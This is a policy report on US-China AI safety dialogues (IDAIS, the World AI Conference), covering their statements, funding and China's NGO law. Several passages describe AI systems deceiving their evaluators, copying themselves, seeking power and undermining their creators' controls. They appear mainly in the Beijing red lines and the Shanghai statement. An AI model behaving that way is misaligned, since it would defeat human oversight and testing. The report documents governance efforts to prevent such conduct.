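| October 2023, Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 of 19 | None from China | Registration of powerful models, audits, a third of research budgets for safety |
| 10–11 March 2024, Beijing | Beijing Academy of AI | 13 of 24 | Senior Chinese officials | Five red lines |
| 5–8 September 2024, Venice | Berggruen Institute | 11 of 31 | International policymakers and former heads of state | Emergency plans, proof of safety, verification |
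| 22–25 July 2025, Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32 | Senior Chinese officials | Safety checks, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe |
| 17–19 April 2026, London | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among them | None from China | Testing and delayed release of dangerous models, defences against cyber and biological attacks |

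The Ditchley participants released their statement just before Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that they wanted governments to register all models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted clear red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but didn't specify what the lines should be.

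The Beijing participants did. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five things that no AI system should do:

1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. Unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
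4. Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The fifth line helps keep the tests for the others reliable, because a model that can deceive its evaluators could pass all of them. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed giving countries access to world markets only if an international audit found their domestic rules strict enough.

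In Venice the group discussed how to enforce such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes only limited testing for models below certain early-warning thresholds. Above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system was safe, and independent auditors would check it. National safety authorities would coordinate through a new international body. The signatories also wanted research on ways for states to check each other's claims, possibly including mechanisms built into AI chips. Such mechanisms are a sensitive subject for Chinese signatories while the US government controls who may buy the best chips.

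The Shanghai meeting focused on deception, and the London meeting on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") reproduces the London text in both languages. The London signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. That ability comes close to the fourth Beijing line.

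### People and access followed the venue

About half of the signatories at the two meetings in China came from Chinese institutions, compared with a fifth at Ditchley and just over a third in Venice. The share rose, fell and rose again as the series moved between Europe and China, so growing Chinese interest over time cannot fully explain the changes. Local partners account for part of the higher share in China. Three of the 13 Chinese signatories in Beijing were current or former leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, and five of the 15 in Shanghai worked for the two host institutions.

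Meeting in Beijing also brought in Chinese companies. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research both signed there, and neither had previously expressed much concern about frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. No Chinese developer had signed at Ditchley. ByteDance had also been absent from the Shaikh Group's talks in Geneva the year before, so getting its head of research to sign a public text was an achievement, although his signature did not commit the company.

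Some of these gains lasted after the series left China. Fu Ying of CISS and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises the State Council, first signed in Beijing. Both signed again in Venice, as did two younger Beijing researchers, and a different Zhipu executive signed there too. The second meeting would probably have been larger than the first wherever it was held, but holding it in Beijing, near the people the conveners wanted to recruit, seems to have helped.

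Official attention differed even more. In Beijing, officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the organisers. The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* presented the officials' presence as a tacit endorsement of the forum and its results. That may overstate their support, since attending a meeting in one's own capital requires little commitment, and polite enthusiasm from unnamed officials is hard to tell from approval.

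The Shanghai meeting took place in the week of the World AI Conference, when many foreign experts were in the city. Around that time Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and the best-known signatory, joined Yao and two American technology executives in meeting Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the official summaries do not reveal which risks they discussed. No comparable Chinese official is known to have attended any of the European meetings. The Venice group presented its text to Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and other policymakers who were experienced in international diplomacy but not especially influential in Beijing.

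### The texts did not

At both Ditchley and Beijing, the signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity, and asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they dropped the word "existential" and asked for a "significant fraction" instead of a third, and they restored neither in London. The language softened over time, whether the group met in China or the West. Perhaps the drafters were learning what policymakers would read, or had moved on to narrower problems.

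Both the Beijing and Venice statements include the most coercive idea, making market access depend on safety rules. As Concordia AI observes, earlier groups had placed most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai group wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls. The most likely reason for the change is that AI companies had by then published evidence of such behaviour. Still, 15 people from Chinese institutions were willing to sign a statement containing that claim in China, days before the country's flagship AI event.

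The wording of the statements reflects the setting slightly more, mostly in translation. The English title of the Beijing statement refers to red lines, while the Chinese title means "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety", which names the host city and omits the red lines. Sharing the benefits of AI broadly, a regular theme of Chinese diplomacy, appears in the Beijing statement but not in the Venice one. It also appears in the earlier Ditchley statement.

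The main phrase in the Venice statement, "global public good", has mixed origins. It had already appeared in the English text of the Ditchley statement, where the Chinese version had only "the common interest of the world". In July 2024, Xue led a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good, and two months later the Venice signatories used the same Chinese term in the title of their statement.

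The London statement's signatories wanted restrictions on both open-weight models, which DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers release, and closed models, which most leading American companies sell. For closed models, they wanted identity checks and close monitoring. They also wanted developers to delay some releases, especially of open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot then recall. That request might make the statement look like the most Western of the five, but the signatories said the United States and China both had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and did not suggest that one was more to blame than the other.

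None of the statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice or London mentions export controls. The closest is the Venice statement's request that states treat AI safety as a cooperative field, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". The Chinese signatories still cared about American pressure. In February 2025 Fu published an article titled "Cooperation for AI Safety Must Transcend Geopolitical Interference". Like Xiao Qian, she made the complaint in her own name and kept it out of the joint work. The containment argument that reportedly took over the official talks in Geneva is absent from the statements written in both China and Europe, which suggests that its absence had more to do with the participants and their unofficial status than with the location.

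### How much five meetings can show

The finding about attendance is fairly solid, because the series happened to alternate between Europe and China and the Chinese share of attendees changed with the location. The venue's effect on the statements is harder to judge, because each group built on the previous statement and took up a new subject. Nobody can know what the red lines would have looked like if the second meeting had been in Venice, and five statements are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the venue on their strength.

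Disagreement may also have gone unrecorded. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the meeting his institution co-hosted. Two of his researchers signed, but his name is not on the published list of signatories. He may have had an institutional reason, or been busy.

Britain and Italy are both American allies, so the series allows a comparison between meetings in China and meetings in friendly Western countries, but not a test of strictly neutral ground. The conveners have never held the dialogue in Switzerland, Singapore or the United States.

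### Traces in policy

Ya-Qin Zhang said in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy, but he did not name a document. He has an interest in saying so because he is a convener, though he is also a well-connected Chinese scientist and may know.

The closest official wording to the Beijing statement is in a standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. The committee tells providers in the standard to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, or replicate or modify themselves. It issued the standard at the end of February 2024, more than a week before the scientists met in Beijing. Some Chinese standard-writers were evidently already thinking along these lines, which may help explain why officials received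 the red lines so warmly.

A better case is the risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled automated AI research, which cover most of the Beijing list. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these red lines. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement, and the framework uses early-warning indicators like the Venice thresholds. But Zhou had proposed "yellow lines" for the same purpose in July 2024, before the Venice meeting, so the influence may have gone from the laboratory to the dialogue, or in both directions. The framework is guidance for developers, and no regulator has to enforce it.

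In China, the dialogue may have contributed most to its participants' careers. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as notable figures in building the China AI Safety and Development Association. All four had signed IDAIS statements. In June 2024, three months after co-hosting the dialogue, the Beijing Academy of AI held a conference where Max Tegmark, an American who had signed the Ditchley statement, raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Chinese panellists responded keenly. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the association's launch in Paris in February 2025 and the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that July.

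Singer and colleagues give the British and American safety institutes announced at Bletchley much of the credit for the association's creation, which is reasonable, since China wanted a counterpart to send to meetings. IDAIS also helped by giving the founders contacts and practice. The association was a body for further foreign dialogue. By mid-2025 it had shown few signs of testing models at home as the British and American institutes do, and domestic rules were still to come.

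Outside China, the red lines have spread mostly among people who already favoured them. Concordia AI cited them in remarks at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and a World Economic Forum article (2025) mentions the Beijing statement when proposing limits on AI behaviour. Bengio, Russell and Zeng have since endorsed a wider campaign, Red Lines. The London demands look closer to what governments did next about non-state actors, though alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model could have prompted both the scientists and the officials to act.

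### Personal standing in place of neutral ground

Co-convening can provide much of what organisers want from a neutral host. A Chinese official who would be wary of an invitation from a Western nonprofit can accept one from Yao, whose scientific work Xi has praised in a public letter. A Western researcher can go to Beijing at the invitation of Bengio and Russell without seeming to attend a Chinese government event. Chinese scientists also co-write the text, which partly answers Cai Cuihong's objection to American-made frameworks. This arrangement has let the group meet in China and gain access to officials that a meeting in Geneva probably would not have had.

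However, the arrangement depends on very few people. Only six people appear on all four published lists, and two of them are organisers. Yao and Hinton are both in their late seventies. A Chinese successor to Yao would need a similar scientific reputation and level of political trust, and there cannot be many candidates.

Relying on a small group also makes agreement look wider than it is. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, cites the association as a hopeful sign and then quotes the fears of its leaders Xue, Zeng and Yao, who also sign the IDAIS statements. Readers who treat the dialogue, the association and the quotations as separate evidence of Chinese concern are counting the same three men several times. Some evidence does come from outside this group. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the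 Politburo on AI in April 2025 and is not on any of the four lists, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape human control.

Sceptics also say that the signatories do not represent Chinese policy, which is an accurate description. When the Safe AI Forum's own researchers, Siddiqui and colleagues, looked for common ground between the two countries, they left out international declarations to capture what each side tells its domestic audience. A statement may not even match a signatory's own position exactly. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed two statements asking for a third of research budgets to go to safety, but shortly after the Beijing meeting he publicly called for 10 or 15%.

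Although the Chinese scientists do not speak for Beijing, they say much the same things at home as they do to foreigners. This is evidence against the stronger version of the charge, that they tell foreigners what they want to hear. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao told a largely Chinese audience that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. In 2021, two years before IDAIS existed, a government advisory body chaired by Xue called for AI to always remain under human control.

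The dialogues have weaker ties to Washington than to Beijing. Bengio and Hinton work in Canada, and only three of the 24 signatories in Beijing were professors at American universities. The dialogues' demands have been presented to Chinese officials twice, but the public accounts of the five meetings describe no similar session with American officials. Access to the Chinese government can help persuade Beijing that AI risk is real, but the dialogues are less useful for telling Beijing what the United States would agree to. The imbalance also gives American critics an easy reason to ask whom the organisers are working for.

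## Western-funded nonprofits as seen from Beijing and Washington

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues, is an American charity, according to its *Our mission*. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that when the forum became independent of the nonprofit FAR.AI, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

### Who pays

Three donors have recorded grants to the forum. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Another is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which records two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. The third is the Packard Foundation, a Californian foundation that a founder of Hewlett-Packard set up. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists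 two more grants.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $580,000 | General support of the forum |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2024 | $500,000 | General support of IDAIS |
| Open Philanthropy | Two grants, undated | $1,167,513 | Work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |

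The total is about $2.7 million, and five-sixths of it came from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The true figure may be higher, because American charities can leave donors' names out of the public copy of their tax returns.

Funding from the two largest donors also overlaps more than it appears to. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety work and gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began listing Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source for many of its grants.

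Tallinn has also funded other groups connected to the dialogues. He gave $631,000 in 2023 for a collaboration with Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and $4 million in 2024 to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. In 2025 he gave $311,000 to the Oxford group that was a partner in the London meeting. He has also given grants in each of the last three years to IAPS, which published Guest and colleagues' advice on choosing funders. The grants are public, and general support gives a donor little control over what 30 scientists will sign. But so few rich people fund work on AI risk that a critic who distrusts Tallinn has a reason to distrust most of the Western side of IDAIS.

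A suspicious reader in Beijing would probably notice another grant on the 2024 list that includes $500,000 for IDAIS. Tallinn gave $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the chip export controls. It is not clear from the entry whether the research favoured tighter controls. Tallinn also paid for prototypes of devices that would enforce limits on how people use AI chips. Such devices could help to enforce export rules or to verify an agreement between the two countries, and the IDAIS signatories in Venice had the second use in mind.

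FAR.AI has a wider funding base. Tallinn gave it about $3.6 million in 2023, the year it took in the Safe AI Forum. Funders committed over $30 million to it for 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the main supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University security centre and the AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, chaired the American commission that in 2021 recommended both military AI talks with China and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American developers created, supports the AI Safety Fund. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies, so leaving FAR.AI made it easier for the organisation to answer questions about corporate influence.

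### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, whose counts and newsletters supply much of the public record of these talks, is a Chinese organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. In a 2024 disclosure, it called itself the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance, and said it had no funding from any government or political group. It had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but named neither the companies nor any donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to Concordia AI from 2021 to 2026.

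Concordia AI's finances are therefore harder to check than the Safe AI Forum's. This matters more now that Concordia AI evaluates frontier models as well as writing about them. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes these evaluations as independent. Without a list of clients, outsiders cannot tell whether any developer whose models Concordia AI tests has also paid it for advice.

Concordia AI's strength is its contacts. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference in Shanghai, belongs to the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance and serves as an expert for the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology (GovAI's *Brian Tse*). He is also an affiliate of GovAI, a research centre in Britain. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng manages Concordia AI's part in Track II dialogues and has written for the international scientific report on AI safety that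 Bengio chairs (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*). In June 2023 Concordia AI co-hosted a full-day safety forum at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, nine months before the academy became the partner for IDAIS. A Western nonprofit would have struggled to do that groundwork. But Concordia AI needs the goodwill of Chinese institutions, which probably limits how bluntly it can write about them.

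### The overseas NGO law

A foreign nonprofit cannot hold a meeting in Beijing without involving the Chinese authorities. Since January 2017, the law on overseas NGOs (境外非政府组织境内活动管理法) has governed what foundations, associations and think tanks from outside mainland China, including those from Hong Kong, do on the mainland. Under this law, the registration authorities are the Ministry of Public Security and the provincial police, whereas Chinese charities register with the civil affairs departments.

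A foreign organisation that wants a permanent presence in China has to open a representative office. It first needs a sponsor, or "professional supervisory unit" (业务主管单位), which is usually a government department on an official list. The sponsor has to agree to oversee work in its field and takes on some responsibility if the organisation causes trouble. The organisation then registers with the police, files a plan of activities every year and submits audited accounts.

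A foreign organisation can hold a single conference under a lighter procedure. It finds a Chinese partner (中方合作单位), such as a state body, a public institution or a registered association. The partner gets whatever approvals it needs and notifies the police at least 15 days beforehand. The money has to pass through the partner's bank account, and the activity can last no more than a year.

An organisation that follows neither procedure is barred from operating in the mainland or paying anyone there to act for it, and a Chinese body that takes its money also breaks the law. Police can question staff, copy documents, stop an event and, in serious cases, detain those responsible for up to ten days. The law also forbids overseas NGOs to carry out or fund "political activities", which it does not define. Scientists who hand officials a list of demands about regulation may not be safe from that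 clause if the authorities turn against them.

Article 53 may exempt some AI dialogues, because it leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals and scientific research institutions to other regulations. A Chinese laboratory could treat a meeting of computer scientists as ordinary academic exchange and seek approval through its own superiors. It is less clear that a policy charity such as the Safe AI Forum counts as a scientific institution. The published accounts of the Beijing and Shanghai meetings do not specify which procedure the organisers used.

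Either way, a foreign convener needs a Chinese institution of some standing. The Safe AI Forum had at least one for each of its meetings in China but needed none in Venice, where it could pay for rooms and flights without sending money through a Chinese account. Chinese academics usually need their employer's permission to travel abroad for work, but the employer handles that. Organisers therefore have a practical reason, created by the law, to meet in a third country even when nobody on the Chinese side distrusts them.

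The law also makes it harder for Western donors to support Chinese groups directly. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a forum post written when its author knew of only one technical alignment group in China, describes a founder who paid for everything himself because he could not navigate Western nonprofit funding. The post does not attribute his difficulty to the law, and one anecdote cannot establish how common the problem was. But an American foundation not registered in China would have had trouble paying him even if he had completed all the paperwork.

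### What Chinese critics object to

Most Chinese complaints in this area are about American policy. At the World AI Conference in 2026, visitors heard more about export controls and blacklisted companies than about tariffs, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Several people told them that limits on computing power can make Chinese AI less safe, because developers with fewer chips can spare fewer for testing. Washington could address that complaint, but a nonprofit could not, regardless of who funded it.

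Western ideas about AI safety get a more varied reception. In September 2026, Chinese experts told Global Times that Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown was meant to contain China, which showed suspicion of a safety proposal as well as of a government. An English text from Fudan University's AI governance centre describes a congressional bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and then a May 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that advanced chips remained essential and warned of loopholes in the controls. Because Anthropic is also one of the companies that talk most about safety, a Chinese reader who encounters both subjects together has some reason to connect safety with export controls.

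On the other side, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing links to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay during Trump's visit to Beijing that drew on Bengio's safety report to argue that AI capabilities were advancing fast and the risks had become global. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which also argues that only China and the United States have the convening power to bring other countries into an effective framework. The think tank evidently did not consider a Western-led report tainted, but it thought governments should do the convening.

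No Chinese official, scholar or state outlet is known to have accused the Safe AI Forum, FAR.AI, IDAIS or their donors of serving containment. Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks that the United States defines alone concerns Washington's rules, and the Global Times experts were talking about a company's chief executive and an American politician. Neither is a judgement of the people who organised the meetings in Beijing and Shanghai.

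Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is an example of how these attitudes can coexist. In 2022 he wrote in China Daily against "exclusive groups" in AI governance, and in 2025 the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed him for a programme about the dominance of Western perspectives. Both appear in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), an American report hostile to him. Yet Zeng signed the statements from the IDAIS meetings at Ditchley, in Beijing and in Venice, which all had a Western-funded secretariat.

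The absence of published attacks is only mildly reassuring. Chinese outlets have little reason to attack an event that a state-backed institution is hosting. An official who distrusted a convener could also tell the Chinese partner privately, or leave the application unanswered.

### Who came back

Attendance offers some indirect evidence. All four signatories from mainland institutions at Ditchley signed again in Beijing and Venice, according to profiles on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website. Of the 13 mainland signatories in Beijing, eight also have an entry for Venice, including most of the academics and former officials. The other five include all four signatories from business: the heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI, ByteDance's head of research and the investor Edward Tian.

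That is a decent return rate for busy people asked to fly to Italy six months later. It fits the view that Chinese participants were comfortable with the organisers, but anyone who distrusted the funding from the start would have declined and so would not be counted. Those who returned may have come because Andrew Yao asked them, and may never have checked who funded the meeting.

Chinese co-hosting is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the NGO law makes some kind of partner almost compulsory. Still, the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation with central and municipal funding, could have refused. If it notified the police as the Safe AI Forum's partner, it also put its own name to the event. Somebody with authority over the academy probably thought the meeting acceptable, but that person may have had no opinion about Tallinn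 or Moskovitz.

### The American accusation

American critics have been more willing to name people. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in the US Capitol on the existential threat from AI, and two of the four speakers, Zeng and Xue Lan, were IDAIS signatories. Less than three weeks later the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, called the panel the culmination of a foreign influence campaign against American AI. It pointed out that Xue advises China's State Council, that both men appear often in Chinese state media, and that Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centres a month earlier.

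The report establishes that the two men have official connections and that Xue has gone on Chinese television to criticise export controls. Its evidence that Beijing was involved in the panel is much weaker, and is largely timing and similar arguments. Xue had also been giving similar warnings at home since 2021, so they were not only for Americans.

The institute accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over AI safety, but until then it wants foreign influence kept out of the American debate. This is its main disagreement with dialogue organisers, who think governments negotiate badly when no one has done preparatory work. The Geneva talks of 2024 support the organisers' view. A critic could fairly reply that experts can meet in private without addressing senators, but the Shaikh Group's private meetings in Geneva also attracted hostile coverage once they leaked.

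The institute's account of the Sanders panel does not mention the Safe AI Forum or any other dialogue convener, but its method would be easy to apply to IDAIS. The institute traces money from rich foreigners to American nonprofits, and Tallinn is a rich foreigner whose money went to one that works with Chinese state-backed institutions.

Some critics object to the partners more than to the message. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (December 2025) criticised MIT, Stanford, Oxford and other universities for joint research with two laboratories that it linked to Chinese state surveillance. The release is about research rather than dialogues, but a convener that co-hosts with a state-backed laboratory is open to a similar charge. The NGO law also leaves conveners with few partners without ties to the state.

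Party politics adds to the problem. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, describes Coefficient Giving as backed by a major Democratic donor and notes that Moskovitz gave $38 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. The article is about election safeguards in AI products, not China, but a Republican official who has read it may hesitate to attend a dialogue that the same donor helped to fund.

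Nobody has measured how many Americans stay away for such reasons. Guest and colleagues warn that officials might see participants as making unauthorised foreign policy, and that employers might keep staff at home for fear of leaking technical knowledge to a rival. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice, is the only employee of a leading American developer listed among the signatories in the IDAIS profiles. No such employee signed in Beijing, though heads of Chinese companies did. American companies' nervousness about the venue could explain this, but so could travel security rules or scheduling conflicts.

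### Remedies and their results

Neither of the forum's two largest known donors comfortably meets Guest and colleagues' test of a neutral funder. Moskovitz is open to criticism in Washington for his political giving, and Tallinn is open to criticism in Beijing over the export-control research. Heide helped write that test, so the forum probably takes their money because it has few other donors to choose from.

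The forum has since widened its funding to include the Packard Foundation, which has no particular reputation in AI safety and whose first listed grant came in 2025, the year after Tallinn's. Packard files its 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a heading that is unremarkable in California but in Beijing resembles the kind of foreign funding that the NGO law was written to control. This suggests that Chinese officials will not always see a donor as neutral when Americans do, though there is no sign that Chinese participants noticed or minded the heading.

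Disclosing funding takes little effort, but disclosure is still incomplete. IDAIS states on its website that no AI company pays the forum, but readers have to search the donors' own databases, which are in English, to learn who does. Guest and colleagues advise people who run dialogues to be open about their motives, because trust suffers when participants discover them later. The same reasoning applies to funding. A list of donors in English and Chinese would not satisfy the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but it would stop critics from presenting grants that are already public as a discovery.

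Organisers can also tell both governments what they are doing. In China, the partner's notice to the police under the NGO law can partly serve this purpose. American law has no similar requirement for a scientific meeting abroad, so the IDAIS organisers, whose known contacts with officials are mostly Chinese, would have to approach Washington on their own initiative. Brookings and CISS split the task, each reporting to its own government.

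Chinese co-ownership has the strongest supporting evidence, mainly the higher Chinese attendance at the two meetings in China and the number of participants who returned. At IDAIS, co-ownership is only partial because the American charity receives the grants. Sharing more control over the grants might reassure Beijing, but it would also give American critics a stronger case that the dialogue serves China. But the forum does not need a Chinese host every time. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both signed in London, where the partner was the Oxford group that Tallinn had helped to fund.

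## The World AI Conference in Shanghai and meetings on Chinese ground

A Western nonprofit did most of the preparation when IDAIS met in Beijing and Shanghai. At the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, the Chinese government is both host and convener. Five central ministries and commissions organised the 2026 conference with the city government, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Beijing therefore controls the guest list, the main agenda and the official record.

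### From trade fair to leaders' platform

WAIC began in 2018 as a showcase for China's domestic AI policy. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how it became a platform for Chinese ideas about global rules while the American presence shrank. In 2019 Elon Musk debated Jack Ma of Alibaba there, and IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were main sponsors. By 2023 Qualcomm was the only American sponsor, according to Silicon UK's *US Firms Keep Low Profile At Shanghai AI Conference*. American companies had started to pull back before a Chinese premier first attended in 2024, so the conference's growing political role cannot be the only reason.

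| Year | Most senior Chinese speaker | Main announcement | Some participants from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment; Dawn Song, Berkeley; Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Global AI Governance Action Plan; proposal for a world AI cooperation body | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google; Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft; Stuart Russell, Berkeley |
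| 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization | Alondra Nelson, formerly of the White House science office; Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks, technology policy analysts; Bill Reichert, investor |

No serving American official appears among the speakers in published accounts of the three conferences. But Tanner and colleagues record that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva ten days before the 2026 conference. The Trump administration was willing to send someone to a large multilateral meeting on AI, but apparently not to one that Beijing ran.

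Thome also notes that the famous Western technologists and former officials who had spoken in earlier years were missing in 2026. Henry Kissinger, one of those Thome lists, had died in 2023, but Musk, Schmidt and Geoffrey Hinton could have come. Other foreigners did come, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 432 foreign speakers.

### What Li and Xi proposed

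In his 2025 speech, Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international body. His foreign audience consisted mostly of officials from developing countries, according to The Star's *China prepares to unseat US in fight for AI market* (2025). The 13-point action plan released at the conference included shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for exchanging information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Concordia AI doubted that much would follow, because the plan appeared under the conference's name rather than the central government's and did not say who would carry it out.

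Xi attended for the first time on 17 July 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the four things he called for: openness and open-source development, secure and controllable AI, mutual learning between civilisations, and a global system of governance with an important role for the UN. Under the second point, he called for early warning and emergency response systems and said AI must always remain under human control. Under the same point, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American chip controls.

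Specialists still thought the safety part was new. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called it Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI specifically. She was less sure that he meant the same thing by loss of control as Western safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group observed that Chinese leaders usually leave safety to the end of a speech, and thought Beijing was taking it more seriously now that Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

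The day before, twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its early plans focus more on training, computing power and data for developing countries than on the dangers of frontier models. At the launch, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years.

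Alvin Wang Graylin, one of three contributors who went to the 2026 conference for Asia Society, describes two views of WAICO. Some see it as a rival to the UN that would set standards first, and others see it as a supplement to the UN's plans for poorer countries. Graylin thinks the first group is right about Beijing's intentions and the second is right about the content, and recommends seeking observer status rather than boycotting WAICO. Participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO "more of an optics exercise". Several also feared that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, would split AI governance into two camps. However, Kazakhstan joined both groups, Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July.

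WAICO can't serve as a neutral convener for the two powers, because China founded it and the United States is not a member. It may still affect their talks if its members adopt Chinese standards for testing models, because American negotiators would then have to take those standards into account.

### The safety forums

The conference also includes more than 100 smaller forums. Concordia AI, which runs one of the main forums on AI safety and governance, counted 15 on those subjects in 2024 and 16 in 2025. At its own forum in July 2024, Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about models that copy and improve themselves, and Song wanted ways to detect an AI agent that starts seeking power as a step towards some other goal. Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, asked for a shared vocabulary so that people in different countries would mean the same thing by terms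 such as "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

The official Geneva talks had taken place seven weeks earlier. According to Concordia AI (2024), Cuéllar and Xue Lan of Tsinghua acknowledged on stage that the two governments may have had different expectations of the Geneva talks. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, suggested "safety in parallel", in which experts would share good practices while each country made its own rules, leaving a high-level agreement for later.

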